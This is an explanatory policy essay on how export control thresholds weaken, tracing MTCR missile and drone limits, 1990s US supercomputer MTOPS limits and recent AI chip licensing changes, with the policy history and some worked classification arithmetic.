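# How Export Control Thresholds Lose Force: From Missiles and Drones to AI Chips

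## What export thresholds are and how they lose force

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Many of them set a threshold, which is a level of performance above which an export needs a licence or officials normally refuse one. The threshold for missiles and drones combines range with payload. For computers it was long based on speed, and for AI chips it is based mainly on processing power.

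Two recent American decisions weakened thresholds of this kind without changing the numbers. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review requests to export large drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, described this as a unilateral reinterpretation of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the voluntary arrangement through which 35 states coordinate their missile exports. Four months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for some advanced AI chips bound for China. The MTCR threshold is still 500 kg carried over 300 km, and the chips still need a licence at the same processing power as before, but the United States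 now reviews applications to export these drones and chips more leniently.

### How a control works

The United States has two main export licensing systems. The State Department licenses weapons, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military uses. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) explains that each item on the BIS control list has a classification number, a technical description and a stated reason for control. Advanced AI chips are classified under 3A090. Whether a chip falls under that number depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), which is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The trigger levels include 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules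 Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*.

Whether a listed item needs an export licence depends on what it can do, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that relatively few dual-use exports need one. Unlisted goods can also need a licence if the seller is shipping them to a weapons programme, under provisions that lawyers call catch-all controls.

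Once an application arrives, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review it alongside Commerce. Each reviewing agency has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and an agency that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. Disputes go through three levels of committee and can reach the President. The review policy sets the position from which officials start. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve, while under case-by-case review they start with no presumption of refusal. Companies are more likely to apply when they do not expect a refusal, so BIS expected its January 2026 change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

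An approval usually comes with conditions. Licences for powerful computers, for example, have typically specified where the machine must be kept and what the buyer may use it for, and American officials are then supposed to visit and check.

A licence exception lets a seller ship a listed item without applying for a licence if the sale meets set terms. One such exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers low-risk destinations. The seller must tell the buyer how the item is classified and obtain a written promise to follow the rules. KPMG (2026) reported that in January 2026 BIS opened this exception to more capable civil drones, such as long-range cargo carriers and crop sprayers, for certain partner countries. Such an exception moves the working threshold only for some buyers.

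### From a voluntary regime to national law

Many thresholds begin in a control regime, a set of shared export rules that is usually voluntary. Members of the MTCR describe theirs as an informal political understanding. It is not legally binding and has no verification system. The members agree by consensus on guidelines and a two-part list. Category I covers complete rockets and drones able to carry 500 kg over 300 km, and their major subsystems. The guidelines set a "strong presumption to deny" exports of these items. Category II covers less sensitive items, whose export governments consider case by case.

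Each member then writes the list into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. The regime makes none as a group, according to the MTCR (2017) handbook. Under its "no-undercut" rule, a government that wants to sell something another member has refused to sell must consult that member first, but can still go ahead with the sale. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar forum for conventional arms and dual-use goods, also have no authority to block one another's sales, according to Fergusson and colleagues.

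Under this division of labour, changing the shared number requires every member's consent, but each country can decide for itself how to treat a product above that number. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) traces American proposals to relax the drone guidelines back to 2017. In 2020, with the shared rules unchanged, the United States adopted a looser policy of its own. A government that cannot get every member to agree has good reason to leave the number alone and change how it treats the products instead.

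### Why rule-makers like numbers

A numerical threshold is clear enough that an engineer can usually tell from a specification sheet whether a product needs a licence, without guessing what an official will think. Outsiders can also check whether a product meets it. Under the January 2026 chip rule, an independent American laboratory must test samples from each batch and confirm the performance that the exporter declared. A threshold is also neutral between firms, since the same ceiling applies to chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD. In a pamphlet, the MTCR similarly presents clear and harmonised rules as a level playing field for states and companies.

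Each export threshold stands in for a capability that governments want to control, and how well it works depends on how closely it tracks that capability. The missile figures, such as the 300 km range, stand in for the ability to deliver a nuclear weapon or, since 1992, a chemical or biological one. Computer speed stood in for the ability to design weapons and break codes, and TPP stands in for the ability to train and run advanced AI models.

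*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a late-1990s study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, set out three premises that must hold for a computer threshold to work. First, there must be security problems of great importance that people cannot solve, or can solve only badly, without high-performance computers. Second, countries of concern must have the scientific and military means to work on those problems. Third, the computers must have features that make them feasible to control. An earlier Stanford study, *Building on the Basics*, used this kind of test to look for workable thresholds. A threshold must be above the level of computing that can no longer be contained and below the level that the important military uses require. If the uncontainable level rises above the military one, no threshold will work. By the late 1990s, the Stanford researchers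 thought computer controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past".

A clear threshold also needs an agreed method of measurement. When France and Britain sold the Black Shaheen cruise missile to the United Arab Emirates, they calculated its range at sea level and got less than the 300 km limit. American officials calculated it at altitude and got more than 400 km, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017). The regime's members standardised the method in 2002.

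### Eight ways a threshold loses force

1. The government raises the number.
2. It changes the measure, so that the same product gets a lower score.
3. It reclassifies the item into a category with easier treatment.
4. It softens the review policy, for example from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
5. Officials keep the strict procedure and grant nearly every licence.
6. The government leaves the rule on the books and stops enforcing it.
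7. Manufacturers design products to fall just below the line.
8. Buyers find a comparable product from a supplier outside the regime.

Raising the number is the easiest of these to see. For computers, American law has required the President to justify an increase to Congress. In January 2002 the threshold for sales to countries such as China, India and Russia rose from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), and GAO, the congressional audit office, examined the reasons in *Export Controls* (2002). Approving most licence applications attracts far less notice. GAO found that in 2001, with the threshold fully in force, exporters filed 16 applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and the government approved 15, including six for China.

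A rule's status can stay uncertain long after an agency says it will not enforce it. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes how companies could not be sure in the meantime which parts still applied.

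Clever design and outside supply can weaken a threshold without any decision by the controlling government. China and the United Arab Emirates are not members of the MTCR, and the Congressional Research Service cites press and expert reports that both have exported Category I drones, though an Emirati official denied it in 2018. A U.S. refusal matters less if the buyer can turn to one of these suppliers instead.

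Several of these methods can also tighten controls. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the performance measures for AI chips to widen the control (Federal Register, 2023). In November 2026, it targeted remote access, the use of chips in another country's data center over a network. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim was to keep buyers from using such access to get around the existing limits. A change of measure is therefore little evidence, by itself, of whether a control is getting weaker or stronger.

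### Where the pressure comes from

Exporters press for looser thresholds because they lose sales under strict ones, and they influence officials because they know the market better. The 2002 threshold increase began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Industry representatives told Defense Department officials that servers at the new threshold speed would be widely available within months, and that foreign firms would take over the Chinese market if the threshold didn't change. The Commerce Department did no formal study, and its officials told GAO that industry had made its case informally. GAO then contacted the ten manufacturers on the government's list and found that only one was making such a server.

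Foreign competition puts pressure on export controls. A product has "foreign availability", in the legal term, when buyers can get a comparable one in sufficient quantity from a source outside the controls. Congress has told the government to consider this since 1969. The reasoning is sound up to a point, because a control on something freely available elsewhere costs exporters money and protects nobody. It is weaker when the rival product is only forecast, as it was in 2002. In the case of drones, foreign rivals already existed, and an American official told Reuters that the 2025 policy would make the United States the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China".

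Allied and partner governments press for looser controls as customers, and sometimes because the controls apply to them. Saudi Arabia had asked for more than 100 MQ-9 drones in the spring before the policy changed, and Al-Monitor (2025) reported interest from American allies in Europe and the Pacific as well. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put limits on friendly countries, and it was suspended amid protests from them and from industry. A government that needs these countries for other purposes finds it hard to keep refusing them.

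Bargaining with the target state differs because the control itself becomes something to trade. In December 2025, the President agreed to allow exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the administration also found grounds for trade action against Chinese practices and then deferred it, but Pillsbury's account does not show that the deferral and the chip decision were exchanged for each other. In *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls the new chip policy a statement of current policy rather than a hard constraint, because the administration can change it at any time. That makes the policy a weak safeguard but easy to bargain with. CNAS thinks Beijing also had leverage, because its unclear stance on whether the chips could enter China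 left it room to bargain before a planned summit.

### Telling erosion from updating

Some loosening only keeps a threshold up to date. Computers improve every year, so a fixed speed limit would soon cover ordinary office machines and overwhelm the licensing staff with applications. An update keeps the same gap between the threshold and the most advanced technology, while erosion reduces the threshold's protective effect. Three questions help to distinguish an update from erosion.

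GAO counted seven revisions of the computer threshold from 1993 to January 2002, which together raised it nearly a thousandfold, or doubled it about every ten months. The threshold rose much faster than the number of transistors on a chip, which was doubling roughly every two years, but transistor counts may be the wrong comparison. The fastest supercomputers, which link many processors together, improved much more quickly than single chips did and are the better guide to the gap that matters.

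*Did a security assessment come before the change?* A 1998 law required the President, before raising the computer threshold, to report on foreign availability, on every militarily significant use of the computers to be released from control, and on how those uses would affect national security. GAO judged that the 2001 justification addressed only availability, and did so poorly. Defense officials told GAO that the figure of 190,000 was based on the market and on a view of what the government could still control. In an earlier review, *Export Controls* (2000), GAO could not assess the previous increase because the government had relied on the terms "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without ever defining them. An increase made without a security assessment may still be right, but there is no way to know what it gave up.

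Of the three questions, whether refusals fell needs the most care. In 2001, 15 of 16 computer applications were approved, so refusals could hardly fall further. The higher threshold instead removed the review and the conditions on each sale. Those conditions were already in doubt, because more than 700 checks on exported computers in China were still outstanding. Under a presumption of denial, a low number of refusals can make a strict control look loose, because companies that expect a refusal don't apply. Applications, approvals and deliveries therefore have to be read together, and even deliveries can mislead. Two months after the President's decision on the H200, Nvidia had sold none to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By then, Chinese customs authorities had reportedly told agents that the chips could not enter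 the country, so the lack of sales was weak evidence that the American control still held.

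## 1987 to 2001: The missile regime sets a range and payload limit

The missile limit grew out of an American worry in the late 1970s that developing countries were assembling nuclear missiles from imported parts. The Soviet Union was selling complete Scud-B missiles to Arab states, but Washington worried more about countries building their own rockets, chiefly Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India. Each also had a civilian nuclear programme and, American officials suspected, a military one. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, notes that all these rocket programmes depended on parts and know-how from a few mostly industrialised countries. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned in 1980 that a buyer could acquire American missile technology "component by component" under normal commercial licences.

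In November 1982 the Reagan administration ordered its agencies to restrain the spread of nuclear-capable missiles, to control civilian rocket technology as strictly as military technology, and to get other suppliers to do the same. The United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Italy began talks the next year, and Canada and Japan joined later, according to the New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*. Former State Department official Vann Van Diepen, in the foreword to Speier's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995), a negotiator's first-hand history, attributes the regime to mid-level experts backed by officials just below cabinet rank.

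The seven governments adopted the rules on 16 April 1987. The White House announcement said that a common list would prevent any of the seven from gaining a commercial advantage (Reagan Library, 1987). American exporters had particular reason to want this, because they already faced United States restrictions that *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) describes as "virtually identical" to the new ones.

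### Why 300 km and 500 kg

The regime's founders set the payload limit at 500 kg because they took that as roughly the minimum weight of a new nuclear state's first warhead. Ozga cites a Canadian government explanation that such states would probably start with heavy and rather crude designs. A missile that could not carry 500 kg was therefore of little use to a country with its first bomb.

Bowen and Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, both explain the 300 km range limit as the strategic distance in the most compact regions where a nuclear missile war might happen. Bowen adds that this mainly meant the Middle East. The Canadian explanation is that 300 km matched the distances in most such regions and was also a convenient and achievable figure on which to build international controls.

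Very few missiles on the market exceeded the limit at first. Tom Karako, a missile defence analyst speaking in CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), said that the Scud was really the only widespread ballistic missile that met the criteria in 1987. The Soviet Union, which made the Scud, was not in the group. A limit is easier to agree on when it blocks few of the members' own sales, and keeping this one meant giving up more sales as more of their products exceeded it.

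The payload limit works best against states at an early stage of nuclear development, because a country that learns to make lighter warheads can deliver them with a missile below the limit.

### Two lists and no enforcer

The U.S. government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987) sets out the original guidelines, which allow governments to approve exports of Category I items only on "rare occasions". These items include subsystems such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets. The buyer's government must give binding assurances about use and resale, and the seller's government is responsible for ensuring that the item is used only for its stated purpose. Governments may not approve exports of factories for Category I systems "until further notice". A system that contains a Category I part is itself Category I, unless the part cannot be separated, removed or copied.

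Category II is a longer list of items a country needs to build its own missiles, including propellants, structural materials, flight instruments and test equipment. Many have civilian uses. For each sale, officials consider the buyer's missile and space programmes, the stated end use and what the item could add to a nuclear delivery system. If the item could contribute to such a system, they must get assurances from the buyer's government here too.

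The regime was deliberately made informal, with no penalties for members that break its rules. Speier, a former negotiator, explains in *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?* that the founders considered treaty-style verification and enforcement but rejected them, partly because missiles vary too much. Anti-tank and air-defence missiles can help a country defend itself, but many of their components also suit more dangerous weapons. Inspectors with enough access to tell the difference might learn the secrets the regime was supposed to protect. Western governments already had a formal committee, COCOM, to review exports to the Soviet bloc, and the founders did not want to create another large bureaucracy. Speier also thought a treaty would encourage governments to treat anything it did not ban as permitted.

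His case for flexibility is reasonable, but flexibility also meant that members did not consistently control the same items, as they found when they later compared their national control lists. In the United States, a Pentagon official said in January 1989 that he had spent two years trying, without success, to get the Commerce Department to control mixers for rocket propellant.

In 1990 Congress added its own penalties, passing a law that required the U.S. government to sanction American and foreign companies that took part in prohibited missile trade. The law barred sanctions if another member government had authorised the sale, except in cases of fraud or misrepresentation. Ozga counted six uses of the law by early 1994. The law gave the regime some force against outsiders but left members largely to police themselves.

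### Why drones count and manned aircraft do not

The 1987 list put cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones in the same entry. Van Diepen told the U.S. Senate in 2002 that drones over the limit had been subject to an unconditional "strong presumption of denial" from the start. Large drones were treated like cruise missiles because both are aircraft without pilots, and Speier argues that above a certain size a buyer can use one in place of the other. The negotiators reached the same conclusion about space launch rockets and ballistic missiles, but the United States took about 18 months to persuade all its partners.

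Manned aircraft can also deliver nuclear weapons, and many can carry 500 kg well beyond 300 km, but the guidelines exempt them. Bowen reports that an American official explained the exemption at the 1987 press conference by saying that missiles offered far more speed and surprise, and that there was "no feasible way" to impose equally effective controls on an aircraft market that was decades old and worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

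The official's argument about speed applies well to ballistic missiles but poorly to propeller drones, which are slower than most fighters. The argument about the market concerns what governments could control, not what was dangerous. Under the resulting rule, removing the pilot can move an aircraft from exempt to Category I. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) covers this case by controlling software for converting manned aircraft into long-range drones. The difference in how the rule treats manned and unmanned aircraft later gave American officials an argument for reviewing large drones as if they were fighters.

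### Trading payload for range

A missile usually flies further with a lighter warhead, so a seller could avoid the limit by advertising a heavy payload and a short range. To prevent this, a clause in the July 1994 annex, reprinted with the U.S. government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1993), requires governments to consider the ability to trade range against payload. A missile advertised as carrying 800 kg over 250 km is therefore Category I if it could carry 500 kg over 300 km.

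Whether it could depends on the rest of the missile. In a simplified calculation that ignores air resistance and the speed lost to gravity during launch, two formulas are enough:

- range = (speed when the fuel runs out)² ÷ gravitational acceleration
- speed when the fuel runs out = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ mass without fuel)

By these formulas, a missile needs to reach about 1,570 metres per second to fly 250 km and about 1,720 to fly 300 km. Suppose its exhaust speed is 2,300 metres per second and its empty body weighs 1,000 kg. It needs about 1,760 kg of fuel to carry 800 kg over 250 km. With the same fuel and only 500 kg of payload, it flies about 324 km, which makes it Category I. If the body weighs 2,000 kg instead, the missile needs about 2,730 kg of fuel to carry 800 kg over 250 km, and cutting the payload to 500 kg extends the range only to about 294 km. This heavier missile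 stays out of Category I, although both would be advertised with the same range and payload.

China's M-11 missile led to a dispute over the regime's range and payload limit. Its stated range was 280 km, but American officials argued that with a smaller warhead it could fly more than 300 km and still carry over 500 kg. China's leaders denied that it exceeded the limit.

For drones, the current definitions of range and payload matter as much as the trade-off between them. Range is the one-way distance a drone can fly on full fuel, at its most efficient speed and height and with no wind, regardless of how far the operator's radio link reaches. A drone that normally flies out and back therefore has a much longer range under the rules than in service. Payload includes removable cameras, sensors and weapons.

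According to the US Air Force, the MQ-9 Reaper carries about 1,700 kg and has a range of about 1,850 km. This puts it in Category I without any trade-off between range and payload. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Modernizing UAV Export Policy for Effective Coalition Forces* (2020) confirms that American export rules treated Reapers like missiles.

The older MQ-1 Predator is a closer case. Its published payload of 204 kg and range of about 1,240 km put it in Category II, but trading range for payload brings it nearer to the Category I threshold. The Predator weighs 512 kg empty and can take off at 1,020 kg, which leaves 508 kg for fuel and payload. If it uses fuel at a steady rate, a 300 km flight takes about 70 kg, leaving roughly 435 kg for payload. That is still below 500 kg, but the result could change if the empty weight already includes removable sensors. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*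 (Kimball, 2020) lists the Predator among the drones affected when the United States relaxed its treatment of slower Category I aircraft, which suggests that not everyone put it in Category II.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The 500 kg payload limit made sense only for nuclear weapons, which need a minimum amount of fissile material, the critical mass. Chemical and biological weapons have no comparable minimum weight, which the MTCR handbook chapter *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* gives as the reason for controlling long-range systems with small payloads.

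Hansard (1990) records a British minister telling Parliament in June 1990 that there were no plans to lower the limit. In January 1993 the members instead added a second test, based on the buyer's intended use. If the exporting government judged that a buyer intended a missile for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the strong presumption of denial now applied whatever the missile's size and whether or not it was listed. The new guidelines also specified that the presumption applied to Category I items "regardless of their purpose", so a seller could no longer argue that the original wording left room for a harmless use.

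By July 1994 the annex had a separate entry, Item 19, for rockets and drones that could fly at least 300 km but did not meet the Category I payload test. These were Category II, so officials reviewed exports of a long-range drone carrying 200 kg case by case and presumed refusal only if they suspected a forbidden use. The current annex also lists some drones of any range if they can spray more than 20 litres of aerosol.

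Ozga considered the 1993 change a substantial tightening "in theory". An engineer can calculate a payload, but officials have to infer intent from intelligence about the buyer, and two governments can reach different conclusions. Small missile systems were also commonly traded, and members sold them to outsiders. The change filled a gap in coverage but relied more on each government's judgement.

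### What the regime stopped

Argentina's Condor II is the best-known success, though it was an embarrassment at first. Argentina described it as a space rocket, but it had a projected range of 800 to 1,000 km. American intelligence concluded in July 1988 that the aim was to supply 200 missiles each to Egypt and Iraq. Many West European firms were helping, some from countries that had just adopted the MTCR guidelines. Sweden and Switzerland, then outside the regime, had also transferred technology.

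The members made Condor a priority at their first policy meeting, in September 1988, and the United States pressed Italy and West Germany to improve their export controls. Argentina announced the end of the programme in 1990. Bowen attributes this largely to the embargo and American diplomatic pressure. Speier also gives some credit to a policy of requiring countries to end suspect missile programmes before joining. Argentina became a member in 1993. The Condor case is good evidence that the 1987 announcement had not been enough and that the regime could work once its members enforced it.

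In Brazil, two firms cancelled missile projects, and officials publicly complained in the late 1980s that the MTCR had set their space launcher back by several years. The complaint is useful evidence because Brazil had little reason to make the regime look effective. But the launcher programme was also short of money, so export controls were not the only cause of delay. South Africa was dismantling its own space rocket programme when the United States changed the terms of membership.

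Under President Clinton's policy of September 1993, applicants had to give up "offensive" ballistic missiles but could keep space launchers. The United States also became willing to consider selling space launch technology to members, where it had previously presumed refusal. Speier objected that the distinction between missiles and launchers had no technical basis and mainly helped Brazil. Van Diepen notes Speier's dislike of the State Department, but the negotiators had rejected the same distinction in 1987. Membership did, however, bring in countries that could otherwise become suppliers. Russia, South Africa and Brazil were all members by November 1995, and 21 countries had joined the original seven by April 1997, according to Burns's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) Marks 10th Anniversary* (1997). The range and payload figures had not changed, but the United States had softened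 its treatment of some items above them to win members.

### What it missed

China and the Soviet Union, two of the largest missile suppliers, took no part in the original talks. In March 1988, China's sale of DF-3 missiles to Saudi Arabia became public. The missiles had a range of about 2,700 km, far above the limit. NTI, a nonproliferation organisation, says that the outcry helped strengthen the regime and that no further sales of this kind followed.

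China's smaller transfers were harder to stop. The United States lifted sanctions over M-11 technology for Pakistan as part of an effort that led China to promise in writing in 1992 to observe the guidelines. It imposed sanctions again in August 1993 for sales of M-11 components to Pakistan. In October 1994, Washington again lifted the sanctions in exchange for China's agreement not to export surface-to-surface missiles covered by the regime (Wolfsthal 1994, *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*). Bowen blames the gap between China's promises and its exports on a fragmented political and military system in which arms exporters had little fear of punishment. Ozga credits the regime with delaying Chinese sales of M-9 and M-11 missiles to Pakistan, so the pressure may have slowed the trade without ending it.

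North Korea sold Scud-B and Scud-C missiles and production technology to Iran and Syria, and continued after the United States sanctioned the companies and agencies involved. By January 1993 it was the only country still willing to export complete missiles in violation of the missile regime's guidelines. Missile sales were a major source of its income, and because it was already isolated and under a broad embargo, the members had little left to threaten it with.

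## 1990 to 2006: Computer speed limits are raised, then remeasured

The missile figures stayed fixed, but American officials kept raising the speed limit for computers, and in 2006 they also changed the unit used to measure speed.

Controlling supercomputer exports was fairly simple during the Cold War. American companies made almost all of the world's few supercomputers, and CoCom, the Western committee on trade with the Soviet bloc, could block a member's sale. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main manufacturers, agreed to coordinate sales to other countries too. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), the two had an early split in 1993, when the United States raised its limit under the agreement to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's consent. Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500. CoCom closed the next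 year, and under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a government could loosen its controls alone.

### How MTOPS measured speed

A computer's MTOPS score, formally its "composite theoretical performance", came from a calculation in three steps:

1. Find how many millions of operations per second each arithmetic unit can perform at its theoretical best.
2. Multiply that rate by 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96), where word length is the number of bits in each number the unit handles. The multiplier is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers.
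3. Add the units together, counting the fastest in full and each of the others at 75%, provided they share memory. Units that do not share memory can count for less, down to 30% in very large systems.

For example, the formula gave an eight-processor server built from Intel's 750 MHz Pentium III chips a score of 12,250 MTOPS. Each chip could do two 32-bit additions and two 32-bit multiplications per clock cycle. The formula treated adding and multiplying as separate units, so each unit scored 2 × 750 × 2/3 = 1,000 MTOPS. The first chip scored 1,000 + 750 = 1,750, and each of the other seven added 1,500. The industry estimate for this server that GAO published in 1999 was 12,251.

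The MTOPS score depended heavily on clock speed and ignored how quickly a machine could fetch data from memory or move it between processors. At a meeting in December 1997, officials, manufacturers and academics found that the real performance of delivered systems varied by a factor of two from their scores.

### The Stanford study and the four tiers

The Commerce Department defined a high-performance computer as one above 195 MTOPS in 1992 and raised the figure to 1,500 in 1994. The next increase drew on *Building on the Basics*, the 1995 Stanford study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart. According to GAO, which reviewed the decision in 1998, the study found that governments could no longer control computers with speeds up to 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and projected that this level would reach 7,000 by 1997. Many American national security programs ran on computers rated at about 7,000 MTOPS, or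 at 10,000 and above. That left a narrow range for a workable limit, starting at 7,000 MTOPS.

The study judged controllability by six factors: a computer's power, its size, how easily the owner could upgrade it, how many units were sold, whether resellers sold it, and the price of an entry-level system. It assumed that a model became uncontrollable after two years on open sale, partly because manufacturers lost track of machines once their first owners replaced them. GAO objected that the study offered no empirical evidence for this and set vague cut-offs. For example, it put the number of units at which tracking became difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand. The study also could not assess what countries of concern could do with the machines, because the US government did not systematically collect that information. The Stanford method was sound, but one of its two limits rested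 on judgement and the other only on American military uses.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers:

- **Tier 1**, including Western Europe, Japan and Canada, needed no licence.
- **Tier 2**, including South America, South Africa and much of South-East Asia, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS.
- **Tier 3**, 50 countries including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, needed one above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and above 2,000 for military or weapons-related buyers.
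- **Tier 4**, including Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, could buy essentially nothing.

Officials grouped countries by their weapons programmes, their own export controls and their relations with the United States, among other criteria. They could not explain to GAO why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers even though, according to their own study, machines twice as fast were uncontrollable. Computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

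### Sales to weapons laboratories and the 1997 law

The new system left exporters to decide whether a buyer in China or Russia was civilian, although only the government had some of the information they needed. By GAO's count, companies then illegally shipped 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that 16 IBM machines went to Arzamas-16, now Sarov, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. Washington had already refused several requests to sell Russia computers for nuclear-related work. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 violations and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Russia kept the computers but, after two years of talks, agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

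In a similar case in China in 1997, a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer without a licence to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese army. The computer went back to the United States that November. In both countries the weak point was the distinction between civilian and military buyers, because a lower speed limit for military buyers did little good if the seller did not recognise them as military.

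Congress responded in November 1997 with provisions in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and needed a licence if Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days. Officials had to check every such machine after delivery, and the President had to send Congress a report justifying each increase in the limits. A higher notification level could take effect only 180 days after the report, a delay Congress cut to 60 days in 2000.

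The notices gave the government a record of sales that it had lacked. By August 1999 it had approved 4,092 computers for tier 3 countries, including 1,924 for China, and only 141 had needed a licence because of a possible military or other sensitive connection. The checks were weaker, because China did not allow any until 1998 and an inspector could confirm where a computer was but not what its owner used it for.

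The notification requirement lost its purpose as the President raised the level at which it applied. In 1997 it covered civilian sales of computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS that needed no licence. According to the *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002), the notification level rose to 85,000 MTOPS in March 2001. The licensing limit was by then the same, so no sales needed a notice but not a licence.

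The law was more effective at preventing the controls from being abolished. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the computer controls but kept them because the law required it. That December, American officials told their Wassenaar partners that they could not support a European Union proposal to drop the MTOPS limit, partly for the same reason. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 provisions.

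### From 7,000 to 190,000

The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose five times in six years. From October 2000 the same limit applied to military buyers, although sellers still needed a licence for any computer meant for nuclear, chemical, biological or missile work.

| Limit (MTOPS) | Announced | In force | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | October 1995 | January 1996 | – |
| 12,300 | July 1999 | August 1999 | 1.8 times |
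| 20,000 | February 2000 | March 2000 | 1.6 times |
| 28,000 | August 2000 | October 2000 | 1.4 times |
| 85,000 | January 2001 | January 2001 | 3.0 times |
| 190,000 | January 2002 | March 2002 | 2.2 times |

The Bureau of Export Administration, later renamed BIS, raised the limit from 28,000 to 85,000 in *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), published the day before President Clinton left office. The bureau's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) had set the 28,000 limit three months earlier.

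The limit rose 27-fold in six years, from 7,000 to 190,000, which is a doubling about every 15 months. But it did not move for the first three and a half years, and from July 1999 to January 2002 it doubled about every seven and a half months.

Ordinary processors improved more slowly than the fastest machines. A 733 MHz Pentium III scored 1,710 MTOPS in October 1999, and most new desktop computers in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000, which implies a doubling every 20 to 32 months. On the Top500 list, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's most powerful computers, the top speed rose from 170 billion calculations per second in November 1995 to 7.2 trillion in November 2001, a 42-fold increase, or a doubling about every 13 months.

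The limit therefore rose slightly more slowly than the speed of the fastest machines, so the increases look like updating. They look worse when compared with military needs, which did not all grow with the technology. A limit that keeps pace with the fastest machines can still allow the export of nearly everything a foreign military would want. A 2001 Energy Department report concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers, and the limit had passed that level in 1999. According to Defense Department figures, machines at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the department's own computing needs.

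Officials also changed the kind of machine they used as a reference. They set the 1999 limit just above the eight-processor Pentium III server described earlier, which they expected on the market in mid-2000. The August 2000 limit was just above another eight-processor machine, expected to score 26,000 MTOPS. In 2002 they switched to a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. One Itanium scored about 6,500 and 32 scored about 190,000, so eight would have scored about 48,000. Most of the last two increases therefore came from counting more processors, and the case for them depended on whether 32-processor servers were as hard to control as the smaller ones.

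### Linking cheap machines

A buyer who could not get one fast computer could link many slow ones into a cluster, which splits a calculation among its computers and exchanges the results over a network. In December 2000, when the limit was 28,000 MTOPS, GAO reported that engineers had reached about 70,000 by May 1999 with clusters of readily available parts. India, a tier 3 country, already had clusters. A Livermore weapons laboratory analysis warned that ignoring them "leads to a false sense of security". GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective because it dealt only with individual machines.

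If clusters were fully equal to single machines, the computer control failed the Stanford study's test. The uncontrollable level would have been 70,000 MTOPS, and the 1998 study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer listed 172 military applications that ran on computers rated at 28,000 MTOPS or less. Those applications probably needed less computing power than their computers provided, because military users tended to run their programs on whatever they had.

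Government agencies disagreed about whether clusters could match single high-performance machines. Clusters work well when the parts of a problem can be computed mostly independently, but badly when processors must exchange data constantly. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. An October 2001 Defense Department study found that clusters did not match the overall performance of single machines from American manufacturers, and advised against using clusters to justify decontrol. Two other Defense offices thought clusters had already made the controls ineffective. The State Department agreed, and pointed out that Los Alamos and Livermore were moving to networks of ordinary workstations.

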